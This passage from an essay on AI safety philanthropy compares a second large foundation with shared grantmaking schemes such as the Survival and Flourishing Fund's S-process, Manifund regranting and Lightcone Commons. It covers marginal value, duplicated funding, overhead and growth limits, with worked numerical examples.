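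Also, the comparison is with Good Ventures' marginal grant, not its average one. In Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), Berger writes that many of its best grants were far above its bar. For these, staff had to recruit a founder or practically build the organisation before there was anything to fund. So an outside grant 3 times as valuable as the marginal one could still be worse than many that Coefficient Giving already makes.

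The estimate also describes recommendations to donors who together give fairly modest sums, just over $200 million in 2025 across all causes. A foundation that gave $1 billion a year to AI safety would quickly fill the best funding gaps. Suppose the first outside dollar is worth 5, and the value falls in a straight line to 1 once outside donors have given $400 million, then stays there. The first $100 million would average 4.5, but the whole $1 billion would average only 1.8. The real rate of decline is unknown, but the value surely falls as outside donors give more.

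The growth in funding in 2026 makes the figure harder to use. Berger warned in March that AI giving might not increase dramatically that year, but by September Coefficient Giving was on track to nearly triple its commitments to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding. A funder that grows this fast may have started funding weaker projects. If its marginal grant is now half as good as before, a project that used to be twice as good as the marginal grant is now four times as good, even though the project hasn't changed. A donor who saw only the multiple would think the opportunities had improved.

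The number of good projects may also have grown as fast as the funding. Coefficient Giving reports that it is finding many opportunities it is excited about and still expects to turn down some good proposals to concentrate on its most important bets. Its staff are less optimistic about returns in global health, where they have more data. Reid (2026), in *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell’s Recommendations for 2027–2028*, acknowledges that more funding "naturally lowers the marginal cost-effectiveness" of GiveWell's grants.

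Some of the gaps for outside donors to fill have also shrunk. Good Ventures relaxed some of its exclusions in late 2025. The November 2026 update of *AI safety funder bulletin* reports that Moskovitz joined Tallinn in funding the Survival and Flourishing Fund's main round and is paying $29 million of about $63 million. His money can now reach projects that the fund's recommenders like but Coefficient Giving's grantmakers would not have funded.

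Limits on the share of a group's income that comes from one funder may matter more than before. Coefficient Giving recommended a $68 million renewal over three years for Epoch AI, which tracks progress in AI. If Epoch wanted at most half its income from Coefficient Giving, it would have to raise about $23 million a year elsewhere. A multiple of 2 therefore still looks plausible for groups that have reached such a limit, and for good projects in areas that Good Ventures avoids. It seems too high for the average dollar from a foundation as big as Coefficient Giving.

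Coefficient Giving is also responding to foundations that don't exist yet. It expects new donors, and it is spending more now partly so that grantees will be big enough to use those donors' money well. Reid gives a similar reason for the extra money for GiveWell, and adds that saving a life costs less now than it will once more funders support the same programmes. A donor who arrives in 2028 may find large AI safety groups that need support, and Good Ventures without a large reserve to provide it. The donor would then pay for grants that Good Ventures might otherwise have saved for, which in effect lets Good Ventures spend more in 2026. This is a good use of the money if early grants achieve more.

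### Paying twice and waiting for someone else

Two funders who don't tell each other their plans can both pay for the same thing. Lewars says this sometimes happens even with large grants. The grantee can usually keep the surplus for the following year, but another group could have used the money in the meantime.

Each may also hope that the other will pay. Suppose two equal foundations both think that a $1 million project would do as much good as $2 million spent on their marginal grants. Either would fund the project if the other wouldn't, but would prefer to spend its own million on something else. Game theorists call this the volunteer's dilemma. If both foundations behave alike and neither knows the other's plan, the stable outcome is for each to pay half the time. The project then gets no funding in 25 per cent of cases, and both foundations pay in another 25 per cent. With five such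 foundations, the project gets no funding in 42 per cent of cases.

In the game, a single foundation would always have paid. Several funders can also solve the game easily when they all know which one will step in. That may be the case now with Coefficient Giving, because smaller funders can look at what it has decided and fill the gaps. A second foundation of equal size would make it less clear which funder would step in.

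The simplest remedy is for the two foundations to talk and pay $500,000 each. Donors can also attach conditions. According to the bulletin, Tallinn tentatively offered $10 million for the first round of Lightcone Commons, the grant programme that Habryka started, if other funders gave another $10 million. The other tentative contributions totalled about $14 million. A condition like this protects a donor from paying the full amount, but if every donor had set the same condition, nobody could have given first.

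Lightcone Commons tries to solve the problem by helping funders who like the same project split the cost, with no commitment required in advance. The bulletin forecast about $45 million in grants from the first round, well above the $15 million to $25 million first planned. Each funder still has a reason to understate its interest in a project so that the others pay more.

### What the newcomer costs

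A second foundation also has to pay for many things the first already has. According to the bulletin, Coefficient Giving had 217 staff in November 2026, and 119 of them worked on grants. Many of the rest worked in areas such as operations, communications and donor relations, and a new foundation would need some staff for these too.

The share of a foundation's budget that goes on staff depends mostly on how much money they move. Suppose each employee costs $250,000 a year, including office and travel. A foundation with $50 million a year to spend would use almost $19 million, or 38 per cent of its budget, if it employed 75 people, the bulletin's count for Coefficient Giving's AI safety work. Ten people would cost only 5 per cent. The commenter who worried about overheads was right about copying Open Philanthropy on a small budget, but a new foundation could choose to keep its staff small.

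A new foundation could also pay others to assess grants. Lightcone Commons charges 5 per cent on top of each grant, which is half the overhead in the table. It keeps 3 per cent, gives 2 per cent to its evaluators, and lowers the fee for funders who move large amounts. But a foundation that relies on the same fifteen part-time evaluators as everyone else adds little judgement of its own.

The investor Warren Buffett avoided nearly all these costs in 2006, when he promised most of his giving to the Gates Foundation instead of building a foundation of the same size. Many people praised the decision. Lewars sees it as a warning because a separate foundation would have made global philanthropy less concentrated, and because Buffett has since changed his mind. Buffett cut the Gates Foundation out of his legacy and, in the summer of 2026, left it out of his regular mid-year giving for the first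 time.

Inexperience probably reduces a new foundation's value more than overhead does. Suppose the foundation's own choices are worth 0.8 in its first year, 1.4 in its second and 2 in its third, with h at 0.1 and f at 0.5. Its dollars are then worth 0.81, 1.08 and 1.35, an average of 1.08 if it spends the same amount each year. A donor who expects to give for 20 years can ignore the first two years. For someone who thinks only the next three years matter, the new foundation is barely better than Coefficient Giving on this measure, and the main reason to fund it is the protection it gives grantees.

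### How fast one organisation can grow

All these calculations assume that Coefficient Giving could spend an extra dollar straight away. If it can't, a new foundation compares more favourably. Suppose the extra money would wait for a year or two, and that the delay halves its value. A dollar given to Coefficient Giving is then worth 0.5. A dollar given to the new foundation also loses some value, because half of it displaces Coefficient Giving's money, and the money this frees up has to wait. With the earlier numbers, it is worth 0.9 × (1 + 0.25), or about 1.13. That is 2.25 times as much as the same dollar at Coefficient Giving, compared with 1.35 times when there was no delay.

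Lewars suggests as a rough rule that no large organisation can more than double its giving from one year to the next. Coefficient Giving and GiveWell together gave away about $1.4 billion in 2025, so he puts their combined ceiling at $2.8 billion. He also notes that the Gates Foundation took about 25 years to reach its present level of giving.

Coefficient Giving's AI safety work has already grown faster than this rule allows. Its technical AI safety giving more than tripled in 2025, and its wider AI safety portfolio is on track to nearly triple in 2026. But Lewars was writing about whole organisations, and one department can grow faster by borrowing staff and attention from the others.

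Some of the growth also comes from Coefficient Giving reporting commitments, which can cover several years. Its grants to Resolution, Redwood Research and Epoch total nearly $300 million, almost a third of the $1 billion it expects to commit in 2026. Epoch will receive its grant over three years and Redwood over two. The shortage of grantmakers still limits how many projects Coefficient Giving can assess. Three large grants take far less staff time than 300 grants of $1 million, so the $1 billion figure is little evidence that it could assess three times as many projects.

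GiveWell's experience in 2026 fits the rule better. Coefficient Giving promised $1 billion for GiveWell's recommendations that year, but by the end of November it had funded 30 grants worth about $373 million. Finding places to spend the money has clearly taken longer than promising it, though more grants may follow in December and GiveWell also has other donors.

Whether the limit matters depends on how much money arrives for AI safety. Stan reports that Berger expects AI wealth to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI both list their shares. If 5 per cent of that, or $2 billion a year, went to AI safety, Coefficient Giving could give away that much in 2027 by doubling once. If 20 per cent did, or $8 billion a year, it would have to double three times and would get there in 2029.

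A foundation that started from nothing in 2027 wouldn't help much with the larger sum, at least at first. Existing medium-sized funders could do more. The bulletin's November forecasts for all funders except Coefficient Giving add up to about $850 million for 2026, so they could give away about $1.7 billion in 2027 if each doubled its giving. Lewars also recommends this approach, telling donors that they don't need to create huge new funders and can enlarge organisations that already give away tens of millions.

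One of these is the Astralis Foundation, which pools money from more than a dozen donors and accepts none from the major AI companies or their employees. It raised and spent over $30 million in its first 18 months and planned to reach about $100 million in 2026 alone. Small funders can evidently grow much faster than the rate in Lewars's rule for large ones.

### Large grants and small ones

A new funder can avoid much of the displacement and duplication by making grants of a different size. In 2025 Coefficient Giving's AI safety grants averaged about $1.8 million, compared with $390,000 at the Survival and Flourishing Fund and $42,000 at Manifund.

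Large funders have a good reason to neglect small grants. A grantmaker who gives out $30 million in a 2,000-hour working year averages $15,000 an hour. If a $50,000 grant takes 40 hours to investigate, the grantmaker could have given out $600,000 in that time, so the small grant has to do 12 times as much good per dollar to be worth investigating. A comment under *Updates on the EA catastrophic risk landscape* makes this point about nuclear security and suggests that the area would suit medium-sized donors who want to specialise. A part-time grantmaker with a budget of $400,000 can spend a week on a single researcher because they have no $10 million grants to work on instead.

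Lewars argues that one organisation should almost never assess both $100 million grants and $100,000 ones, because they need different deadlines, checks and attitudes to risk. He would like some funders to start organisations, others to help them grow, and the largest to support those that succeed. Coefficient Giving took a small step in this direction in September 2026, when it gave BlueDot Impact, a much smaller funder, its programme of grants for people changing careers.

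But it hasn't given up small grants, and its history suggests that it shouldn't. In 2019 it gave $250,000 to a summer programme that some students were running as a side project. The programme became MATS, which had five fellows in its first cohort and now trains about 100 at a time. Berger counts the grant among the early ones that mattered most. A funder that waits for others to find such groups will probably meet them later and know them less well.

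Specialising by size also does little for grantees that have grown too big for small funders to support. Protecting them requires a second funder that makes large grants, and that funder can't avoid competing with Coefficient Giving for some projects.

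## Several decision-makers over one pot of money

A new foundation needs years to hire staff and learn from its grants. A donor who mainly wants different judgement can get it sooner by letting several people decide how to spend the same money. Jaan Tallinn has done this longest in AI safety, through the Survival and Flourishing Fund. The fund's late-2019 round gave out $2 million, according to its *SFF Grant & Application Announcements*, and the 2025 round gave out about $35 million.

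### How the S-process works

The S stands for simulation, because the software lets everyone try out many ways of delegating the donor's money before any of it is given out. For each round, the organisers and the donor draw up a list of candidate recommenders and invite some of them. Recommenders must at least skim every eligible application, but they choose which ones to evaluate properly.

Applicants usually need a grant from a "speculator" before they can be evaluated in a round. Tallinn or an adviser to the fund selects the speculators, who can make quick grants from their own budgets. Most groups get this money within a month of approval. A speculation grant guarantees the applicant a place in the round. Recommenders can add other applicants, but the Survival and Flourishing Fund reports that over 95 per cent of the applications evaluated in past rounds had a speculation grant. A project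 therefore usually needs only one speculator's support to be considered, but has little chance if no speculator likes it.

Each recommender then tells the software how much good each successive dollar would do at each organisation. The value of an extra dollar normally falls as an organisation gets more money, since it pays for its most useful work first. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (2023) describes an algorithm in which the recommenders take turns allocating money according to their own valuations. They discuss the results, voting on which topics to take first, and can change their valuations until the end of the last meeting.

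Tallinn likewise states how much he values letting each recommender direct more of his money. He can adjust the final amounts and make grants that the process as a whole didn't endorse.

Suppose a donor gives two recommenders, Ruth and Omar, $300,000 each to allocate in steps of $100,000. They score what each successive $100,000 would achieve at three projects.

| Project | Ruth's scores | Omar's scores |
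|---|---|---|
| Testing lab | 7, 4, 3, 2 | 10, 9, 8, 7 |
| Training course | 6, 3, 1, 0 | 7, 6, 5, 4 |
| Unusual theory | 8, 5, 1, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |

Ruth goes first and gives $100,000 to the theory, which she scores at 8. Omar gives $100,000 to the lab. Ruth scores the lab's first $100,000 at 7, but Omar has already paid for that, and she scores the second at only 4. So on her next turn she picks the course, at 6. Omar adds to the lab, Ruth returns to the theory at 5, and Omar gives his last $100,000 to the lab.

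The lab gets $300,000, the theory $200,000 and the course $100,000. Omar thinks the theory is worthless, but he can't stop Ruth from funding it. If the software had averaged their scores and spent the $600,000 on the highest averages, the lab would have received $400,000, the course $200,000 and the theory nothing.

Discussion could change the result. Suppose Omar points out a flaw in the theory, and Ruth lowers her first two scores for it from 8 and 5 to 4 and 2. If they run the process again, the theory gets $100,000, the course still gets $100,000 and the lab gets $400,000. The donor could also overrule Ruth by giving Omar the whole budget, and the theory would then get nothing.

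### How varied the results are

The Survival and Flourishing Fund's S-Process is meant to favour projects that at least one recommender is excited about over those that everyone finds acceptable. The 2025 round had twelve recommenders, with six on the main track, three on a track about freedom and three on one about fairness. According to the fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025), the AI & Democracy Foundation received $195,000, all from the fairness track, and the Simon Institute for Longterm Governance received $400,000, all from the main track.

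More than a third of the listed grants had money from only one of the three tracks. Recommenders on the other tracks hadn't necessarily rejected these projects, since a recommender may pass over a good project that someone else has already funded. But recommenders clearly disagreed about some grants. The fund marks a grant as controversial when a recommender wants to disown it publicly, and at least two wanted to disown the grant to Ovelle Bio, which still received $667,000.

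This applies the either-can-fund rule within one donor's budget, so it has the same weakness with dangerous projects. However, the donor can block a dangerous grant, whereas separate foundations can't block each other's grants.

The donor also decides whose judgement counts most. The fund had expected each of the freedom and fairness tracks to direct $2 million to $4 million. The three freedom recommenders directed $14 million, or about $4.7 million each, while the fairness recommenders directed $0.6 million each. Excluding $3.6 million that followed an average of everyone's valuations, the money was at most as spread out as if nine recommenders had directed equal amounts, though there was still effectively one donor.

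Lightcone Infrastructure ran Lightspeed Grants in 2023, with Tallinn again as the main donor and about five evaluators whom it picked for their reasoning ability and networks, according to *Launching Lightspeed Grants*. The program aimed to decide within 60 days and recommended $9.62 million. It can also be compared with the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which was running a round at the same time with a similar pool of applicants but different recommenders.

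Only about a third of the groups that the fund's recommenders supported also received a Lightspeed grant. SecureDNA got $33,000 from Lightspeed and $803,000 from the fund. The two panels probably disagreed less than these differences suggest, because Lightspeed also funded many individuals, and the fund took Lightspeed's decisions into account to avoid paying twice. Even so, Tallinn's money reached many projects that either panel alone would probably have missed.

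It is much harder to tell whether the grants were good. The 2025 figures allow a rough check on the quick grants, because the recommenders later spent more time evaluating the same groups. The speculators had given about $7.7 million to groups on the final list, and only $0.6 million of it exceeded what the recommenders thought those groups should get. Secure AI Project, for example, had received $520,000 and kept it, although the recommenders settled on $383,000. But the list leaves out any group that received a quick grant and then no recommendation, and the worst mistakes would be among those grants. The recommenders may also have been influenced by knowing who had already been funded.

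### Budgets for individuals

Regranting is simpler than the S-process, because each person gets a budget and spends it without combining valuations with anyone else. The FTX Future Fund's regrantors found the recipients of more than half its grants within a few months, which suggests regranting is a fast way to find projects. But the fund collapsed before most of those projects had time to produce results, so its record provides little evidence about their quality.

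Manifund's programme is much smaller, and its regrantors gave away an average of about $150,000 each in 2025. One regrantor can be enough to keep a project going. For example, Joel Becker gave $150,000 to Lyptus Research, a young AI safety group in Sydney, which was all it had raised on the platform. Other projects attract several regrantors, such as Lightcone Infrastructure, which received $135,000 from four.

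A donor can compare regrantors' published reasons with what the grantees later achieve. These comments also show how independent the regrantors are. Becker wrote on Manifund that his latest view of the Lyptus team was "extremely heavily influenced by colleagues". Asking colleagues was sensible, but if they also advise other regrantors, the same few opinions may determine how several budgets are spent.

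After a round of the S-process, the fund refills speculators' budgets by paying them back for grants that the recommenders endorse. Suppose a speculator has $100,000 and makes ten grants of $10,000. If the recommenders later support nine of these projects, the speculator gets $90,000 back, but if they support only two, the speculator gets $20,000. This protects the donor from careless speculators. However, it also rewards those who can predict the recommenders' taste, and someone who is right about projects that the recommenders undervalue will run out of money. A donor who wants unusual judgement would have to refill budgets on some other basis, such as what the projects had achieved after two years.

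### Lightcone Commons

Tallinn and Moskovitz both put money into Lightcone Commons, which opens the S-process to any donor who expects to give at least about $50,000 in a round. It grew out of the software behind the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Lightspeed Grants. Oliver Habryka (2026), in *Lightcone Commons*, listed tentative first-round contributions, including about $5 million from Moskovitz and about $2 million from the Long-Term Future Fund. Moskovitz planned to give $10 million over the first year if the first round went well.

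Each evaluator submits a "funding order", a list of projects in the order they would fund them. Donors can make their own list, or choose which evaluators to follow and with how much of their money. They can also bring in their own evaluators. If two donors want to fund the same project, they split the cost in proportion to how much they are giving in the round.

Suppose one donor is giving $10 million and thinks a project should get $90,000, while another is giving $5 million and thinks it should get $150,000. They share the first $90,000, with the larger donor paying $60,000 and the smaller one $30,000. The smaller donor, who wants the project to get more, then pays the remaining $60,000 alone, and neither donor can block the other's grant.

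The platform makes it easier for a donor to consult several people. Habryka recommends about 10 hours of reading and listening to debates for a donor who doesn't yet trust any of the evaluators, and about 50 hours for one who wants to choose projects directly. The platform also saves applicants time, because it has imported applications from Manifund and the Long-Term Future Fund. Applications made through the Lightcone Commons page *Apply via the Epistemics Fund*, for a fund that the nonprofit Ought sponsors, also enter the standard round.

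Two of the seven evaluators Habryka named at the platform's launch, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz and Nate Soares, had already been recommenders in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2025 round. A group they misjudge in one process may therefore face them again in the other. Soares is also president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which received $1.6 million in the 2025 round, although nearly all of it came from a track he wasn't on. In a small field, the people who know enough to judge projects often run organisations that need grants.

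Pay could also make evaluators more alike. With the 2 per cent fee, an evaluator with $3 million to recommend earns $60,000. The fee attracts capable people but also gives them a reason to recommend what donors already like. They can earn just as much by persuading donors to support strange projects, but that is harder.

In *Introducing Lightcone Commons*, Zvi Mowshowitz called the platform a strong implementation of an "urgently needed and excellent idea". He has taken part in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's process four times, so he knows the method well, but he was also about to become a paid evaluator.

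The first round's grants had been decided by mid-November 2026, according to Lightcone Commons' *An end-to-end platform for ambitious philanthropy*. The funder bulletin's forecast of about $45 million suggests strong donor interest, but it will take a year or more to see what the grantees do with the money.

### How much time a good decision takes

Muehlhauser had doubts about some of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's grants, partly because he had information about the grantees that recommenders with less time than his team might have missed.

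Lightcone Commons illustrates how large the difference in time could be. If each of its fifteen evaluators directs $3 million in the first round, a new evaluator who spends 70 hours on it would direct about $43,000 per hour of work, nearly three times the $15,000 an hour in the earlier example of a Coefficient Giving grantmaker. In later rounds, Habryka expects evaluators to need at least 20 to 30 hours, which would raise the figure to about $120,000 an hour for the same $3 million, though many evaluators will probably spend longer.

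The comparison is a little unfair to the evaluators, because they often choose among organisations they have known for years. Muehlhauser's team also spends much of its time creating new organisations rather than assessing applications. The Survival and Flourishing Fund has done some of this work too, through a committee it set up in 2024 to make grants without waiting for applications. Part-time evaluators seem well suited to deciding whether an established group should get another $500,000. They are less likely to notice that a founder left a previous job after a dispute, unless somebody tells them.

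A commenter on Muehlhauser's post suggested that his team at Coefficient Giving tell the fund why it had not funded particular applicants. The recommenders could then fund a group with more confidence if it was only waiting in a queue, and avoid a group if Coefficient Giving knew of misconduct there. But if Coefficient Giving also shared its opinion of the research, the recommenders might start deferring to it, and Tallinn would be paying them to repeat another funder's judgement.

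### Dividing decisions inside Coefficient Giving

Coefficient Giving already divides its work among teams and funds. Its AI safety grants come mainly from the Navigating Transformative AI Fund and the Global Catastrophic Risks Opportunities Fund, and other donors can add money to its funds alongside Good Ventures. Separate teams work on technical safety and on AI governance. These divisions let people specialise, but they provide few competing judgements. If the governance team turns down a think tank, the technical team is unlikely to fund it instead.

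Individual grantmakers have a lot of influence over which projects are seriously considered, but most can't make a grant alone. A grantmaker with an unusual opinion has to persuade a colleague, whereas a recommender in the S-process can spend the budget even if all the others object.

Coefficient Giving could change this without hiring anyone. If 30 grantmakers each had $3 million a year that nobody else could veto, they would control $90 million, less than a tenth of what the organisation expects to commit to AI safety in 2026. Open Philanthropy's old 50/40/10 rule similarly let a tenth of each portfolio go to grants that the leaders couldn't imagine supporting. Independent budgets would help most with projects that one grantmaker understands much better than the rest. They would do little to counter beliefs that all 30 share, so outsiders would have to control some of the money.

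Moskovitz has begun to do this outside Coefficient Giving. His contributions to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's main round and the first round of Lightcone Commons total about $34 million. That is about 3 per cent of what Coefficient Giving expects to commit to AI safety in 2026, but nearly as much as the Survival and Flourishing Fund gave in 2025.

### Compared with a separate foundation

| Arrangement | Whose judgement counts | Time to a decision | Cost | If the main donor leaves |
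|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | any recommender with a budget | 6 to 8 months a round, faster for speculation grants | staff, software and recommenders' time | one other large donor remains |
| Manifund's regranting | any one regrantor | usually under two weeks | very few staff | budgets shrink |
| Lightcone Commons | any donor or evaluator with a budget | about two months | 5% of grants | several smaller donors remain |
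| Coefficient Giving | a grantmaker and one approver | typically 1 to 3 months | staff already in place | most of the money goes |
| A separate foundation | its own staff | slow at first | depends on staff, perhaps 5% to 40% | its own money remains |

If the aim is only to diversify judgement, the shared arrangements do at least as well as a separate foundation. A donor can choose twelve people who disagree and change some of them after each round, whereas a foundation's staff tend to hire people like themselves. Recommenders can also keep their main jobs, so researchers can take part without giving up research. A separate foundation is better when a project needs months of work from somebody who will stay involved for years.

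Shared arrangements can be fast, but some are slow. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's full round takes longer than most of Coefficient Giving's investigations, mainly because the participants have to wait for one another. Habryka hopes to move Lightcone Commons to monthly rounds in 2027, which he thinks would cut the average wait to two or three weeks. Its "direct grantors" can already make grants between rounds from budgets a donor gives them.

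None of this gives grantees much protection from the donor. Even if recommenders unanimously support a group, Tallinn can still refuse to pay or cancel the next round. Lightcone Commons offers a little security, because donors who confirm their final amounts promise to pay within two months, and Habryka will bar anyone who doesn't pay on time. But the promise covers only one round, and the threat of being barred would hardly deter a donor who already planned to leave.

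The Survival and Flourishing Fund tries to reduce dependence on Tallinn by making some grants conditional on money from others. About $9.7 million of its 2025 recommendations were matching pledges of this kind. The Centre for the Governance of AI could claim up to $696,000 if it raised four times that amount, about $2.8 million, elsewhere. The pledge will make the group much safer when Tallinn leaves if it brings in new donors, but it will make little difference if those donors would have given anyway.

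A donor can give up control by handing over the money in advance. One commenter told Habryka that a programme funded by Open Philanthropy adds no independent donor, but made an exception for an endowment that Open Philanthropy couldn't take back. For $300 million, a donor could set up an independent charity and let 20 people each give away $5 million a year for three years. The donor might choose the first 20, but the charity's trustees would choose their replacements, and the charity could keep funding a grantee the donor had come to dislike. It would be as legally independent as a second foundation and need very few full-time staff.
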